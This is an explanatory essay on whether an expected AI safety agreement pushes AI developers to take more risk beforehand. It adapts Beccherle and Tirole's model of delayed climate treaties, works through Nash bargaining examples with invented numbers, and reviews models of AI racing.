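# Does an expected safety agreement lead AI developers to take more risk beforehand?

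## What developers would bargain over, and why timing matters

A safety agreement is a deal between companies or between states that limits the risky development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). Such deals are rarely settled quickly, and the parties tend to see them coming, so there is a period when each party is still unrestricted but knows it will have to bargain. Economists have studied this period for climate treaties. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2010) built a model in which regions that negotiate late go on to pollute more than they would have under an immediate treaty, and in some cases more than they would have with no treaty at all. If the same logic holds for AI, developers may take more risk now because they expect limits later.

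In a simple example, two developers, A and B, train frontier AI systems, the most capable that anyone can build at the time. Both expect to sign an agreement limiting frontier training in two years, and nothing binds them until then. A developer here is any company or state that builds frontier AI and could join the agreement. Before signing, each must decide how many chips to buy, how large a model to train and how much testing to do before release. Some of this spending is risky investment, meaning that it increases both the developer's own capability and a danger that everyone shares. A larger training run may be risky investment, while a longer round of safety tests is not.

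Both sides may want a limit and still delay signing it. Beccherle and Tirole list several causes of delay in climate talks, and most of them have plausible counterparts in AI. The means of checking compliance may not exist yet. Negotiators at Kyoto and Copenhagen lacked a reliable measurement of emissions, and AI developers might similarly lack an accepted way to verify how much computing power a rival uses for training. One side's government may oppose any deal, and the other side may do better to wait for a new government than to compensate the present one. Early talks may also break down because each side knows things about its own costs that the other does not.

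### How the gains divide

Suppose that if the talks fail, A ends up with 4 and B with 2, in billions of dollars or any other unit that both value alike. Economists call these amounts disagreement payoffs or threat points. If the talks succeed, the two together have 10. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, which the parties bargain over. A party's bargaining power, written α, is the share of this surplus it gets, and the shares add up to one.

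The standard rule for the outcome is the Nash bargaining rule. In the version with side payments, which Beccherle and Tirole use, each party gets its disagreement payoff plus its share of the surplus:

A's payoff = A's disagreement payoff + α × (agreed total − A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

With equal bargaining power, A receives 4 + 2 = 6 and B receives 2 + 2 = 4. If A had three quarters of the bargaining power, it would receive 4 + 3 = 7 and B would receive 2 + 1 = 3.

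The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which sets out conditions that a reasonable settlement between two rational people should meet, rather than modelling offers and counter-offers. The conditions are that no other available settlement is better for both, that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the settlement, and that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally. The only settlement that meets all of these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two gains. In the example, gains of 2 and 2 have a product of 4, while gains of 3 and 1 have a product of 3. Later economists introduced α when they dropped the symmetry condition to allow for unequal power.

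Side payments can greatly change how a bargain divides the gains. In an example from Nash, two men barter goods without money, and the best swap gives one a gain of 12 units and the other 5. If they can also trade in money that they value equally, each gains the same amount. In a climate treaty, the payment could be cash or a generous allocation of pollution allowances. AI developers might also use cash, or a larger quota of permitted training. If they built a system jointly, equity shares are one thing they could divide in different ways, as Torges mentions in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Where no such payment is possible, the simple formula no longer holds, although disagreement payoffs still affect the outcome.

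The formula also shows what A can do before the talks to gain more from them. In the table, the agreed total stays at 10 and bargaining power stays equal.

| Change before the talks | A's disagreement payoff | B's disagreement payoff | Surplus | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A improves its own by 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| A worsens B's by 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
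| Each improves its own by 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

With equal bargaining power, A gains half a unit whether it raises its own disagreement payoff by one unit or lowers B's by one. More generally, if A's bargaining power is α, it gains 1 − α from raising its own payoff and α from lowering B's. With α at three quarters, A gains 0.75 from lowering B's disagreement payoff and only 0.25 from raising its own. A may even gain from a danger that threatens both of them, if B would lose sufficiently more than A, which is the idea behind brinkmanship.

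The parties reach an agreement in every row, so the disagreement payoffs are never paid out. A still earns more by improving its disagreement payoff, but the effort is a waste for the two parties together. Suppose that improving one's own disagreement payoff by 1 costs 0.3. If only A does it, A nets 6.2 instead of 6, and B drops from 4 to 3.5. If B does it too, the split returns to 6 and 4, but each has spent 0.3, so A keeps 5.7 and B keeps 3.7. Either party would do worse by abstaining alone, since A would get 5.5 if only B made the improvement, and B would get 3.5 if only A did.

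When both developers build, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each party's choice is the best it can make given the others' choices. The concept comes from Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, and is distinct from his bargaining rule. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put it as a test: if all parties announced their choices at the same time, nobody would want to reconsider.

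The example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Holt and Roth caution that people in experiments often cooperate in such games, at least to some degree. The equilibrium here therefore identifies a pressure on the parties but may be a poor forecast of their behaviour.

So far the agreed total has stayed at 10, but it would fall if extra building left behind dangers that no later limit can undo, such as a stolen copy of a powerful model. At equal power, A bears only half of that fall. A would therefore still gain from building as long as the total fell by less than 0.4, even though the two developers together would lose up to 0.7.

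Nash's 1950 bargaining rule assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent. That is plainly false of AI developers, who can take each other's customers and expose each other to accidents. Nash (1953) relaxed the assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which extends the theory to situations where parties can make threats. However, a party may not want to carry out its threat when the time comes. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties that deal with each other repeatedly, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in the original one-off setting. Investing before the talks is another way to make a threat believable, because it works as a commitment. If a developer already has a data centre, others can believe that it would go on training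 if the talks failed.

A more serious doubt is whether the parties will agree at all. The rule assumes that they will, and that they share an idea of how to divide the gains. Torges, whose main concern is bargaining between AI systems, points out that parties with different but reasonable ideas of a fair division can fail to reach a deal, even when both would have preferred almost any deal to none. If that happened to A and B, they would end up using the capability they had built up for the talks, with the danger that creates.

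### Three reasons to speed up

Developers have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with an agreement, the best known being the race against competitors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what a company may gain by being first. It can keep its innovations secret or patent them, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. Testing takes time and so puts these gains at risk. Even in a race with no finishing line, a company may hurry merely to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A weaker advantage would also mean less pressure to cut corners.

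Even a developer with no rivals could spend too little on safety, because companies underspend on preventing harm to outsiders that they do not have to pay for. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Climate researchers call the same problem free-riding, since each country bears the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit.

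Another motive, shown in the example of A and B, is to improve one's position in a coming deal. This is the only motive that makes the expected agreement itself a cause of risk. Beccherle and Tirole distinguish it from free-riding and treat it as an additional harm from delaying an agreement.

All three motives lead to the same visible behaviour. A developer that buys more chips and shortens its tests may be racing, ignoring the harm to others or preparing to negotiate, and quite possibly doing all three. Only the bargaining motive depends on the prospect of a deal. Without that prospect, the developer would still race and ignore the harm to others, but it would have no reason to strengthen its position for talks. This difference is hard to observe, and a company's remark that it needs to stay ahead does not reveal its motive, since being ahead is useful both in a market and at a negotiating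 table.

### More risk than when?

The claim that an expected agreement makes developers take more risk needs a point of comparison. They may take more risk than if they signed a deal today, or more than if no deal ever came. Beccherle and Tirole use both benchmarks and call them the first best and autarky, respectively. In both, the parties have no later negotiation to prepare for, and so no bargaining motive.

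A delayed agreement is one that everybody expects but that binds only after a period in which developers are free to choose how much risk to take. If it is worse than an immediate agreement but better than none, signing sooner would be better, but a late deal is still worth having. If it is worse than no agreement, announcing talks without restraining anyone in the meantime could do harm.

In the example, A can make an investment that costs 0.3, raises its own disagreement payoff by 1 and leaves the agreed total at 10. A deal signed today would rule this out, because the investment uses up money and adds nothing to what the parties share. If no deal ever came, A would keep the whole unit and net 0.7. If A expects a deal in two years, it gets only half of the unit through bargaining and nets 0.2. So A takes more risk than under an immediate deal, but has less incentive to do so than if it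 expected no deal. If the investment cost 0.6, A would make it only when it expected no deal.

Now suppose A gives up the 0.3 and the only effect is to lower B's disagreement payoff by 1. If no deal were coming, A would hurt B and gain nothing from it. If A expects a deal, it gains 0.5 from the bargaining, for a net gain of 0.2. Here the prospect of an agreement creates a risk that would not otherwise exist.

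Most real investments both strengthen the investor and weaken its rival. A developer that buys up scarce chips, for example, leaves fewer for its rival. If the agreed total does not change, the formula implies that an expected deal makes such an investment more attractive than it would be with no deal when the rival's disagreement payoff falls by more than the investor's own rises. This holds for any positive α. At equal power, a chip purchase that adds 1 to A's disagreement payoff and takes 2 from B's is worth 1.5 to A if a deal is coming, and 1 if it is not.

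## A model of an agreement that comes late

The earlier examples treated the agreed total and the disagreement payoffs as fixed numbers. In practice, both depend on what the parties would do with and without a deal, which depends on what they built beforehand. Beccherle and Tirole model this for two regions that share an atmosphere. Their model is about pollution, but its payoff equation gives a simple test for whether an expected deal makes any party, including an AI developer, invest more than it would if no deal were coming.

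### Free choice first, negotiation later

The model has two dates. At date 1 each region chooses an environmental policy on its own, knowing that talks will follow. The policy could be a pollution standard, an amount of green investment or a number of pollution permits to sell in advance. A laxer policy makes it more expensive to cut pollution later. For example, a region that builds many coal-fired power stations today will find it costly to reduce its emissions in ten years.

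At date 2 the regions negotiate how much each will pollute. They choose the levels that maximise their joint payoff and use a side payment to divide the surplus according to the Nash bargaining rule. If the talks failed, each region would choose the level that was best for itself and ignore the harm to the other. The payoffs from those choices are the disagreement payoffs.

Whatever policies the regions chose at date 1, they pollute less with a deal than without one. A region that chose a laxer policy pollutes more in either case, so the early policy works as a commitment, much as a finished data centre does for an AI developer.

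Beccherle and Tirole study how waiting for a treaty affects pollution after the treaty is signed. They mostly leave out pollution at date 1, which free-riding already makes too high.

### Three ways to gain from a lax policy

Suppose that region A is considering a slightly laxer policy. One possible gain comes from brinkmanship. A would now pollute more if the talks failed, and B would suffer for it, so B has more to lose from failure and will accept worse terms. For each unit by which A relaxes its policy,

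brinkmanship effect = α × harm to B per unit of pollution × extra pollution by A if the talks fail

where α is A's bargaining power. The effect is large when A has most of the bargaining power, because A then collects most of whatever B's disagreement payoff loses. It is also large when B is very sensitive to pollution.

The next effect works through A's own disagreement payoff. A coal plant is worth more to a region that will run it all year than to one that will have to switch it off for half of the time. Since A would pollute more without a deal, a lax policy is worth more to it if the talks fail than if they succeed:

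effort substitution effect = (1 − α) × (value of the laxer policy if the talks fail − its value under a deal)

This effect is strongest for a region with little bargaining power. Such a region ends up with little more than its disagreement payoff, so it plans almost as if no deal were coming. Beccherle and Tirole called this "effort rebalancing" in their May 2010 working paper and "effort substitution" in their 2011 article.

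The third effect, raising the rival's cost, appears only if harm is convex, meaning that each additional tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before. If A is bound to pollute heavily, every tonne that B emits does more damage to B itself. B would therefore cut back if the talks failed, and A would benefit from the cleaner air:

raising-rival's-cost effect = (1 − α) × harm to A per unit of pollution × cut in pollution by B if the talks fail

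A region that never expects a treaty has no reason to engage in brinkmanship, but the other two effects apply to it in full because it is certain to face the no-deal outcome. The prospect of talks therefore adds brinkmanship and weakens the other two effects, by half if bargaining power is equal.

### Worse than a deal today, and sometimes worse than none

All three effects encourage laxer early policies than a treaty signed at date 1 would. Beccherle and Tirole prove that regions that negotiate late choose laxer early policies than they would under an immediate treaty, and also pollute more later, even after signing. The result holds for any division of bargaining power. It depends mainly on the assumption that a laxer early policy makes later pollution more valuable to the region.

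Beccherle and Tirole have no such general result for the comparison with no treaty at all, where later pollution may be higher or lower. Açıkgöz and Benchekroun (2017), in *Anticipated international environmental agreements*, likewise conclude that an expected agreement may raise or lower emissions before it takes effect.

The payoff equation in the model shows what the comparison depends on. It has the same form as the rule in the earlier examples:

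payoff when a deal is coming = payoff when no deal ever comes + α × surplus

A party that chooses its investment with a deal in prospect is therefore maximising its ordinary no-deal payoff plus a share of the surplus. One more unit of investment affects both parts. The effect on the no-deal payoff is the same in either world, so the difference is

extra incentive from expecting a deal = α × change in the surplus caused by one's own investment

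Under the surplus test, an expected deal makes a party invest more than it would in a world without deals only if the investment enlarges the surplus. The party invests the same amount if the investment leaves the surplus unchanged, and less if the investment shrinks it. A party with no bargaining power (α = 0) behaves as if no deal were coming.

The previous section's rule for chip purchases is the special case of the surplus test in which the agreed total stays the same. The test also covers investments that change the total.

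Two versions of the climate model show that its results depend heavily on the details of its assumptions. In both, regions can replace dirty equipment at date 1 and replace more of it at date 2, and each unit of pollution does the same harm as the last. In the December 2010 revision, the cost of replacing equipment at date 2 depends only on how much a region replaces then. The treaty makes each region replace a fixed extra amount, regardless of how much dirty equipment is left. The surplus is therefore fixed too, so Beccherle and Tirole find that early investment is the same whether or not regions expect a treaty. Later pollution is lower with the treaty.

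In the May 2010 working paper, Beccherle and Tirole assume instead that the later work costs more when there is more dirty equipment. The treaty now makes each region replace a larger share of its remaining dirty equipment, so it creates a larger surplus when a region has kept more of it. As a result, regions invest less in green equipment than they would if they never expected to negotiate.

Whether they also end up polluting more depends on whether the early neglect outweighs the cut that the treaty brings. In a footnote, Beccherle and Tirole give a case with quadratic costs in which it does. If replacing a fraction z of the equipment early costs βz²/2, region A's later pollution is higher with a treaty than without one when

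share of equipment left dirty if no deal ever comes < α × (1 − c) × harm to B per unit of pollution / 2β

where c is the harm per unit to both regions together, provided that regions expecting a treaty leave at least some equipment dirty. The footnote drops the factor 1 − c in its last step and so overstates the range of costs for which this happens, but the conclusion stands.

Suppose that a unit of pollution costs each region 0.25, bargaining power is equal and β is 0.23. Each region would replace 95 per cent of its dirty equipment at date 1 if no treaty were coming, but only 88 per cent if it expected one. Expecting a treaty raises later pollution per region from 0.037 to 0.058 and each region's total cost, including the harm, from 0.124 to 0.134, so both regions would be better off if they had never expected to negotiate. The prospect of a treaty increases pollution only when β is between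 about 0.20 and 0.25, where early replacement is so cheap that the regions would do most or all of it if no treaty were coming. Beccherle and Tirole note that Harstad, using a model without a final period, also found that short-lived climate agreements can lead to more pollution than no agreement.

The surplus test assumes that what a party earns at date 1 does not depend on whether a deal is coming. This assumption can fail for pollution permits, because buyers who expect a treaty to make permits scarce will pay more for them today. Beccherle and Tirole point out that the price of permits in the European Union's trading system fell by 21 per cent in 2009 as a satisfactory agreement became less likely. The recession may explain some of this fall, but the price fell by 9 per cent immediately after the disappointing Copenhagen conference.

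A region can exploit this by selling permits in advance at the high price that buyers expect under the treaty. In the model, regions do this when a treaty is coming but not otherwise. In one simple case, the early sales exactly cancel the treaty's cut, so later pollution is the same as if nobody had negotiated. That case assumes that demand for permits is linear and that governments value pollution at the profit it brings domestic firms.

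Something similar could happen with AI. If investors expected a cap on frontier training to make permitted data centres scarce, they might pay more for such centres now. Developers would then have a reason to build before the deal, even if building did not improve their position in the talks.

### A worked example with two developers

The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Beccherle and Tirole, but it has the same structure as their model. Two developers each build capacity k, such as data centres, at date 1. Building earns a developer k − k², so it is profitable only if k is less than 1.

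At date 2, each developer uses its capacity k at an intensity x by training and running frontier systems. The two developers' total capacity is K, and their total use is X. Each developer earns kx − x²/2, so use is more valuable to a developer with more capacity. Each also bears a harm of X²/4. This harm is convex, and doubling total use quadruples it.

If the talks fail, each developer increases its use until its gain from one more unit equals the harm it suffers from that unit. The gain is k − x and the harm is X/2, so x = k − X/2. Adding the two developers' choices gives X = K − X, so total use is K/2.

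Under a deal, the developers count the harm that one more unit does to both of them, which is X. Each then chooses x = k − X. Adding the two choices gives X = K − 2X, so total use is K/3, a third less than without the deal.

Putting these levels of use back into the payoffs gives the two developers' combined payoff at date 2, with kA and kB for their separate capacities:

with a deal: (kA² + kB²)/2 − K²/6

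without a deal: (kA² + kB²)/2 − 3K²/16

surplus: 3K²/16 − K²/6 = K²/48

The surplus grows with capacity, so by the surplus test the developers should build more when they expect a deal. Working through each situation separately shows how much more.

If no deal ever comes, a developer gets k − k² from building and k²/2 − 3K²/32 at date 2. Adding capacity raises both k and K, so the marginal gain is 1 − k − 3K/16, and the developer builds until this reaches zero. Both developers build the same amount, so K = 2k and k = 8/11, or about 0.727.

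If both expect a deal at date 2 and have equal bargaining power, each also gets K²/96, which is half of the surplus. This adds K/48 to the value of one more unit, which becomes 1 − k − K/6 and reaches zero at k = 0.75.

If they sign a deal today, it covers both capacity and use, and they choose both to maximise their combined payoff. One more unit of capacity is then worth 1 − k − K/3 to the two together, so they add capacity until this value falls to zero, at k = 0.60.

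| Situation | Capacity of each | Total use at date 2 | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal today | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| No deal ever | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.264 |
| A later deal that both expect | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.281 |
| A later deal that neither expects | 0.727 | 0.485 | 0.287 |

Developers build the most capacity when they expect a late deal, but total use falls from 0.727 with no deal to 0.50. The late deal is therefore clearly better than no deal if the danger comes from running powerful systems without limits, but slightly worse if it comes from the capacity itself or from the work needed to build it.

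The last row separates the effect of the deal from the effect of expecting it. A surprise deal would raise each developer's payoff from 0.264 to 0.287. Because developers expect the deal and prepare for it, they get only 0.281, so preparation removes about a quarter of the gain.

Most of the excess capacity would exist without any deal. Each developer builds 0.727 rather than 0.60 because it ignores the harm it does to the other, and the coming negotiation raises this only to 0.75. The three effects explain why the negotiation adds so little. The next table shows how much each effect adds to the value of one more unit of capacity when both developers have built 0.75.

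| Effect | A deal is coming | No deal ever |
|---|---|---|
| Brinkmanship | 0.141 | 0 |
| Effort substitution | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Raising the rival's cost | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.219 |

The last unit of capacity loses 0.25 when judged by how much the developer will use it under the deal. The three effects together offset exactly that loss, and brinkmanship accounts for more than half of the offset. But the prospect of a deal also halves the other two effects, which cancels most of what brinkmanship adds.

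If the developers in the example could reach a partial agreement today to build no more than 0.60 each, they would get the full 0.30 even if they left everything else until date 2. Beccherle and Tirole similarly recommend that countries unable to agree yet on an ambitious climate treaty should at least limit how many permits they sell in advance or save for later use.

### What changes if harm is linear

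Now suppose each unit of use harms each developer by 0.2, regardless of total use. Everything else stays the same. Without a deal, each developer chooses x = k − 0.2. With a deal, each counts the harm to both and chooses x = k − 0.4.

The deal now reduces each developer's use by 0.2 and yields a surplus of 0.04, however much capacity the developers have built. By the surplus test, expecting a deal should not affect how much they build, and it does not. Each builds 0.80 whether or not a deal is coming. Total use is 1.20 without a deal and 0.80 with one. A deal signed today would reduce capacity to 0.60 and total use to 0.40.

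Beccherle and Tirole report the same result for their model with linear harm and symmetric quadratic payoffs. Brinkmanship still occurs, but the weakening of effort substitution exactly offsets it. With convex harm, as in the main example, larger capacity makes the deal's cut larger and more valuable, so the surplus grows.

If each additional unit of use did less harm than the one before, the result in this example would reverse. The surplus would shrink as capacity grew, and developers expecting a deal would build less than if no deal were coming. Whether the expectation of a deal speeds developers up or slows them down therefore depends on the shape of the harm curve, which is unknown for AI. Harm might rise steeply if failures in many powerful systems make each other worse, or level off if a single system could already do most of the damage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg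 and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race or hold back, and assumes that the risk of disaster grows more and more slowly as capabilities move further ahead of safety. It is a different kind of model, so the result does not transfer directly, but its assumption shows that convex harm cannot be taken for granted.

The surplus test also applies to safety work. Suppose that research before the talks reduced the harm in the main example by a fifth, from X²/4 to X²/5. Unlimited use would then be less harmful, so the surplus from a deal would fall from K²/48 to about K²/53. A developer that expected a deal would lose part of its gain from the research because it would share a smaller surplus. It would therefore have less reason to do the research than a developer that expected no deal.

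### How well the model fits AI

The model assumes that the parties can pay each other. In the main example they do not need to. When both use their capacity at the jointly best level, each gains K²/96 over its disagreement payoff, even if one has built more than the other, so the surplus is already divided equally. The capacity of 0.75 therefore does not depend on money changing hands. This is a feature of equal power and equal harm, though, and one developer will often have more to lose than the other. (The next section takes up unequal power and larger numbers of parties.)

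A payment between states could take the form of access to technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States slows its AI development and China in return gets the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic benefits. Such payments are easier to imagine between governments than between companies, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that even a coordinated pause after a failed safety evaluation may raise antitrust concerns. A lab that paused on its own would be unlikely to break the law, but a contract to pause might, and paying a competitor to train less would be unlikely to reduce that risk.

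The model also assumes that a deal is certain to come, which is far from true for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a full draft agreement for states but recommends starting with smaller steps because the political will for the whole agreement does not yet exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether anyone could verify such an agreement and whether states would accept the monitoring.

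Doubt about the deal weakens the bargaining motive in proportion to the chance of failure. If the talks succeed with probability q, the extra incentive is q × α × the change in the surplus. In the main example, each developer then builds 24/(33 − q). With an even chance of success, that is 0.738, about halfway between 0.727 with no prospect of a deal and 0.75 with a certain one. If the talks then fail, total use is also 0.738, slightly more than if nobody had ever expected an agreement, so expecting a deal that never arrives does a small net harm in this example. The formula leaves out the possibility that a developer might hold back for fear that a visible build-up would wreck the talks.

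Some proposals have the timing the model describes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and pause frontier development in 2035. If both governments came to expect this, the years before 2029 would be date 1.

### A disaster before the talks

In the climate model, both regions always reach the negotiating table. AI developers might not, if the capability they build up for the talks causes a disaster first. Let p be the probability of a disaster before signing, and suppose that it would wipe out everything both developers stood to gain at date 2, with or without a deal. Write S for the surplus, S′ for the amount that one more unit of a developer's capacity adds to it, and p′ for the amount that the same unit adds to the probability of disaster.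 The surplus test becomes

extra incentive from expecting a deal = α × [(1 − p) × S′ − p′ × S]

The developer gets the larger surplus only if there is no disaster, so the gain S′ is weighted by the probability 1 − p. Building more also raises the risk of losing the whole surplus, which the term p′ × S represents. A developer that expects a good agreement therefore has more to lose from an early disaster than one that expects no agreement. In the main example, the developer's share of the surplus makes date 2 a third more valuable to it.

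How much this matters depends on how quickly the danger rises with capacity. If the risk of disaster, p, is proportional to total capacity, the extra incentive in the main example is multiplied by 1 − 1.5p, so a 10 per cent risk makes it 15 per cent weaker. An expected deal would make the developers build less than they would without one only if the risk exceeded two thirds. That threshold would be lower if the danger rose more steeply with capacity.

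Gan uses an illustrative scenario, not an estimate, in which unrestrained development over 18 months carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with most of the danger in the last three months. The chance of a catastrophe in the first 15 months works out at about 29 per cent. If the developers signed after 15 months, a little more than half of the extra incentive would remain. The 75 per cent risk would make the extra incentive negative if they signed only at the end. These figures combine two very different models and show only that the date of signing can matter a great deal.

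The risk of disaster also discourages building when no agreement is expected, because it threatens what the developers would earn anyway. Fudenberg and Koh study the case without an agreement and find that a higher risk favours restraint when a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

All of this assumes that the developers themselves would bear the loss. An accident that mainly harmed other people might leave both companies in business and still able to negotiate. They would then have little reason to take p′ into account, and the bargaining motive would remain nearly as strong. The same is true of a developer that wrongly believes its systems are safe.

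## How the number of parties and their bargaining power change the result

The main example had two developers with equal bargaining power, but frontier AI has more than two, and some will have more bargaining power than others. In the example, unequal power mainly changes which developers build, and adding more parties changes how much everyone builds.

### When one developer bargains better

Suppose that A obtains 80 per cent of the surplus and B 20 per cent, so α is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The surplus is still K²/48. One more unit of capacity therefore adds K/24 to it, and the developer that builds the unit keeps its own share of that increase. The value of one more unit to a developer becomes

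1 − k − 3K/16 + αK/24

Each developer builds until this value falls to zero. Adding the two conditions cancels α, because the shares sum to one, so the total is K = 1.5 however the developers divide the surplus. A builds 0.769 and B builds 0.731, whereas each would build 0.75 with equal bargaining power.

A builds more because it keeps more of what its capacity adds to the surplus. The three effects from the climate model also differ greatly in size between the two developers. Brinkmanship accounts for 0.225 of A's total strategic gain of 0.269 from its last unit of capacity, but only 0.056 of B's 0.231. B builds mainly because its capacity would be worth more if the talks failed (0.100) and because a large capacity would make A cut back in that case (0.075). Beccherle and Tirole describe the same pattern for strong and weak regions.

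In their account of early permit sales, a region with no bargaining power and a region with all of it can both choose to sell early, for different reasons. The region with no power sells because each permit earns the high treaty price but reduces the region's own disagreement payoff only by the lower price that would hold without a treaty. The region with all the power sells to make failed negotiations worse for the other side.

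Unequal power matters more for the payoffs than for total capacity. A ends up with 0.300 and B with 0.262, slightly less than the 0.264 that B would get if no deal were coming. B's share of the surplus is worth only 0.009, which is less than B loses from the extra capacity the two developers have built. B will still sign, because by then the capacity exists and B would lose the 0.009 by refusing. In this example, a developer that expects less than about 23 per cent of the surplus would prefer that no talks were planned. B would do better with an immediate deal on the same 80–20 terms, which would give it 0.279.

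In the linear version of the example, bargaining power does not affect how much anyone builds, because capacity does not change the surplus. Beccherle and Tirole find the same when harm is linear and a region's early choices only add a fixed amount to its later pollution.

A technical lead raises a developer's disagreement payoff, not its α. A small company that can wait longer for a settlement could have a higher α than the market leader.

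### From two developers to ten

Suppose instead that there are n equal developers, each with bargaining power 1/n. Each earns the same as before from building and using capacity, and each still bears a harm of X²/4, where X is the developers' total use.

If the talks fail, each developer again chooses x = k − X/2, and adding up the n choices gives X = 2K/(n + 2). Under a deal, each counts the harm to all n developers and chooses x = k − nX/2, which gives X = 2K/(n² + 2). Putting these levels back into the payoffs gives, for each developer at date 2:

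without a deal: k²/2 − 3K²/(2(n + 2)²)

share of the surplus: 3K²/(2(n + 2)²) − K²/(2(n² + 2))

A developer that expects a deal gets the sum of these two amounts, and the terms with (n + 2)² cancel. Adding the k − k² that it earns from building, its whole payoff is

k − k²/2 − K²/(2(n² + 2))

One more unit of capacity is then worth 1 − k − K/(n² + 2). Setting this to zero, with K = nk because all developers build the same amount, gives

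k = 1/(1 + n/(n² + 2))

The same steps give k = 1/(1 + 3n/(n + 2)²) if the developers never sign a deal and k = (n² + 2)/(2n² + 2) if they sign one today.

| Developers | Capacity of each: deal today | No deal ever | Later deal that all expect | Total use: no deal ever | Total use: later deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.529 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 0.364 |
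| 10 | 0.505 | 0.828 | 0.911 | 1.379 | 0.179 |

The prospect of a deal raises capacity by 3 per cent with two developers, 9 per cent with four and 10 per cent with ten. The absolute increase is largest with eight developers and shrinks beyond that, because each developer would build close to the maximum of 1 even without that prospect.

The deal also becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows. With ten developers, each would lose 0.228 if no deal ever came and gain 0.089 from a late one. If the danger comes from use, having more parties therefore strengthens the case for even a late deal, and if it comes from capacity, the case against a long delay.

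Part of this result follows from the assumption that every developer bears harm of X²/4. Each newcomer then adds another victim as well as another source of harm, so the total harm from a given level of use grows in proportion to n. If the total harm is instead fixed at X²/2 and divided equally, ten developers would build 0.784 each with no deal and 0.917 with a later one, a wider gap than in the table.

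### Why small parties still build

A developer with only a tenth of the bargaining power still responds to the talks, because its capacity adds much more to the surplus when there are many parties. In the delayed-deal equilibrium, one more unit of capacity adds 0.06 to the surplus with two developers, 0.36 with four and 1.00 with ten. A tenth share of the increase with ten developers is 0.10, about three times the 0.03 that a half share is worth with two.

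Beccherle and Tirole give a similar explanation for small countries. A small country has little bargaining power, which weakens brinkmanship, but other countries bear nearly all of the harm from its pollution, which strengthens it. In their proof, the total harm per unit of pollution grows about as fast as bargaining power shrinks. If total harm per unit stayed fixed while each country's power went to zero, brinkmanship would disappear.

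Beccherle and Tirole conclude that when harm is linear and there are very many countries, expecting a treaty always leads to laxer early policies than expecting none. In the two-party example, linear harm produced no such difference. The results differ because talks weaken effort substitution only in proportion to α, which is close to zero for a small country, while the effect of brinkmanship does not shrink.

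In the linear version of the example, each unit of use again harms each developer by 0.2. With up to four developers, each builds 0.80 whether or not it expects a deal. With ten, one unit does a total harm of 2, more than it could earn, so a deal would stop all use. Developers that expect such a deal still build 0.909 each, though all of this capacity will be idle after signing. They would build 0.50 if they cared only about the profit from construction.

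### More competitors in a race without talks

Race models leave out bargaining and isolate the effect of competition on risk. In a race, the effect of an extra competitor depends on where the danger comes from and on how much a small lead is worth.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses how much safety to add, which lowers its performance by the same amount. The team with the highest performance wins, and the probability that its system causes no disaster equals its level of safety. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The key assumption is that even the slightest lead wins the whole race, so a team can go from losing to winning by giving up a little safety.

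*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to end in disaster.

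The model also has a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that they do so because a disaster caused by one firm would hit the others whether or not they had taken part, so each may as well try to win. This result depends on a firm being unable to escape the danger by leaving the race.

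Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make disaster less likely because firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in a small market. The example with capacity k excludes this possibility because its developers spend nothing on safety.

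*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of these economists, reaches the opposite result about the number of parties. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in a later contest, but a catastrophe hits everyone if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. A player therefore gains no safety by being more careful than its most reckless rival, so all players settle on the same level of restriction. Only the player that values victory most determines which levels can last.

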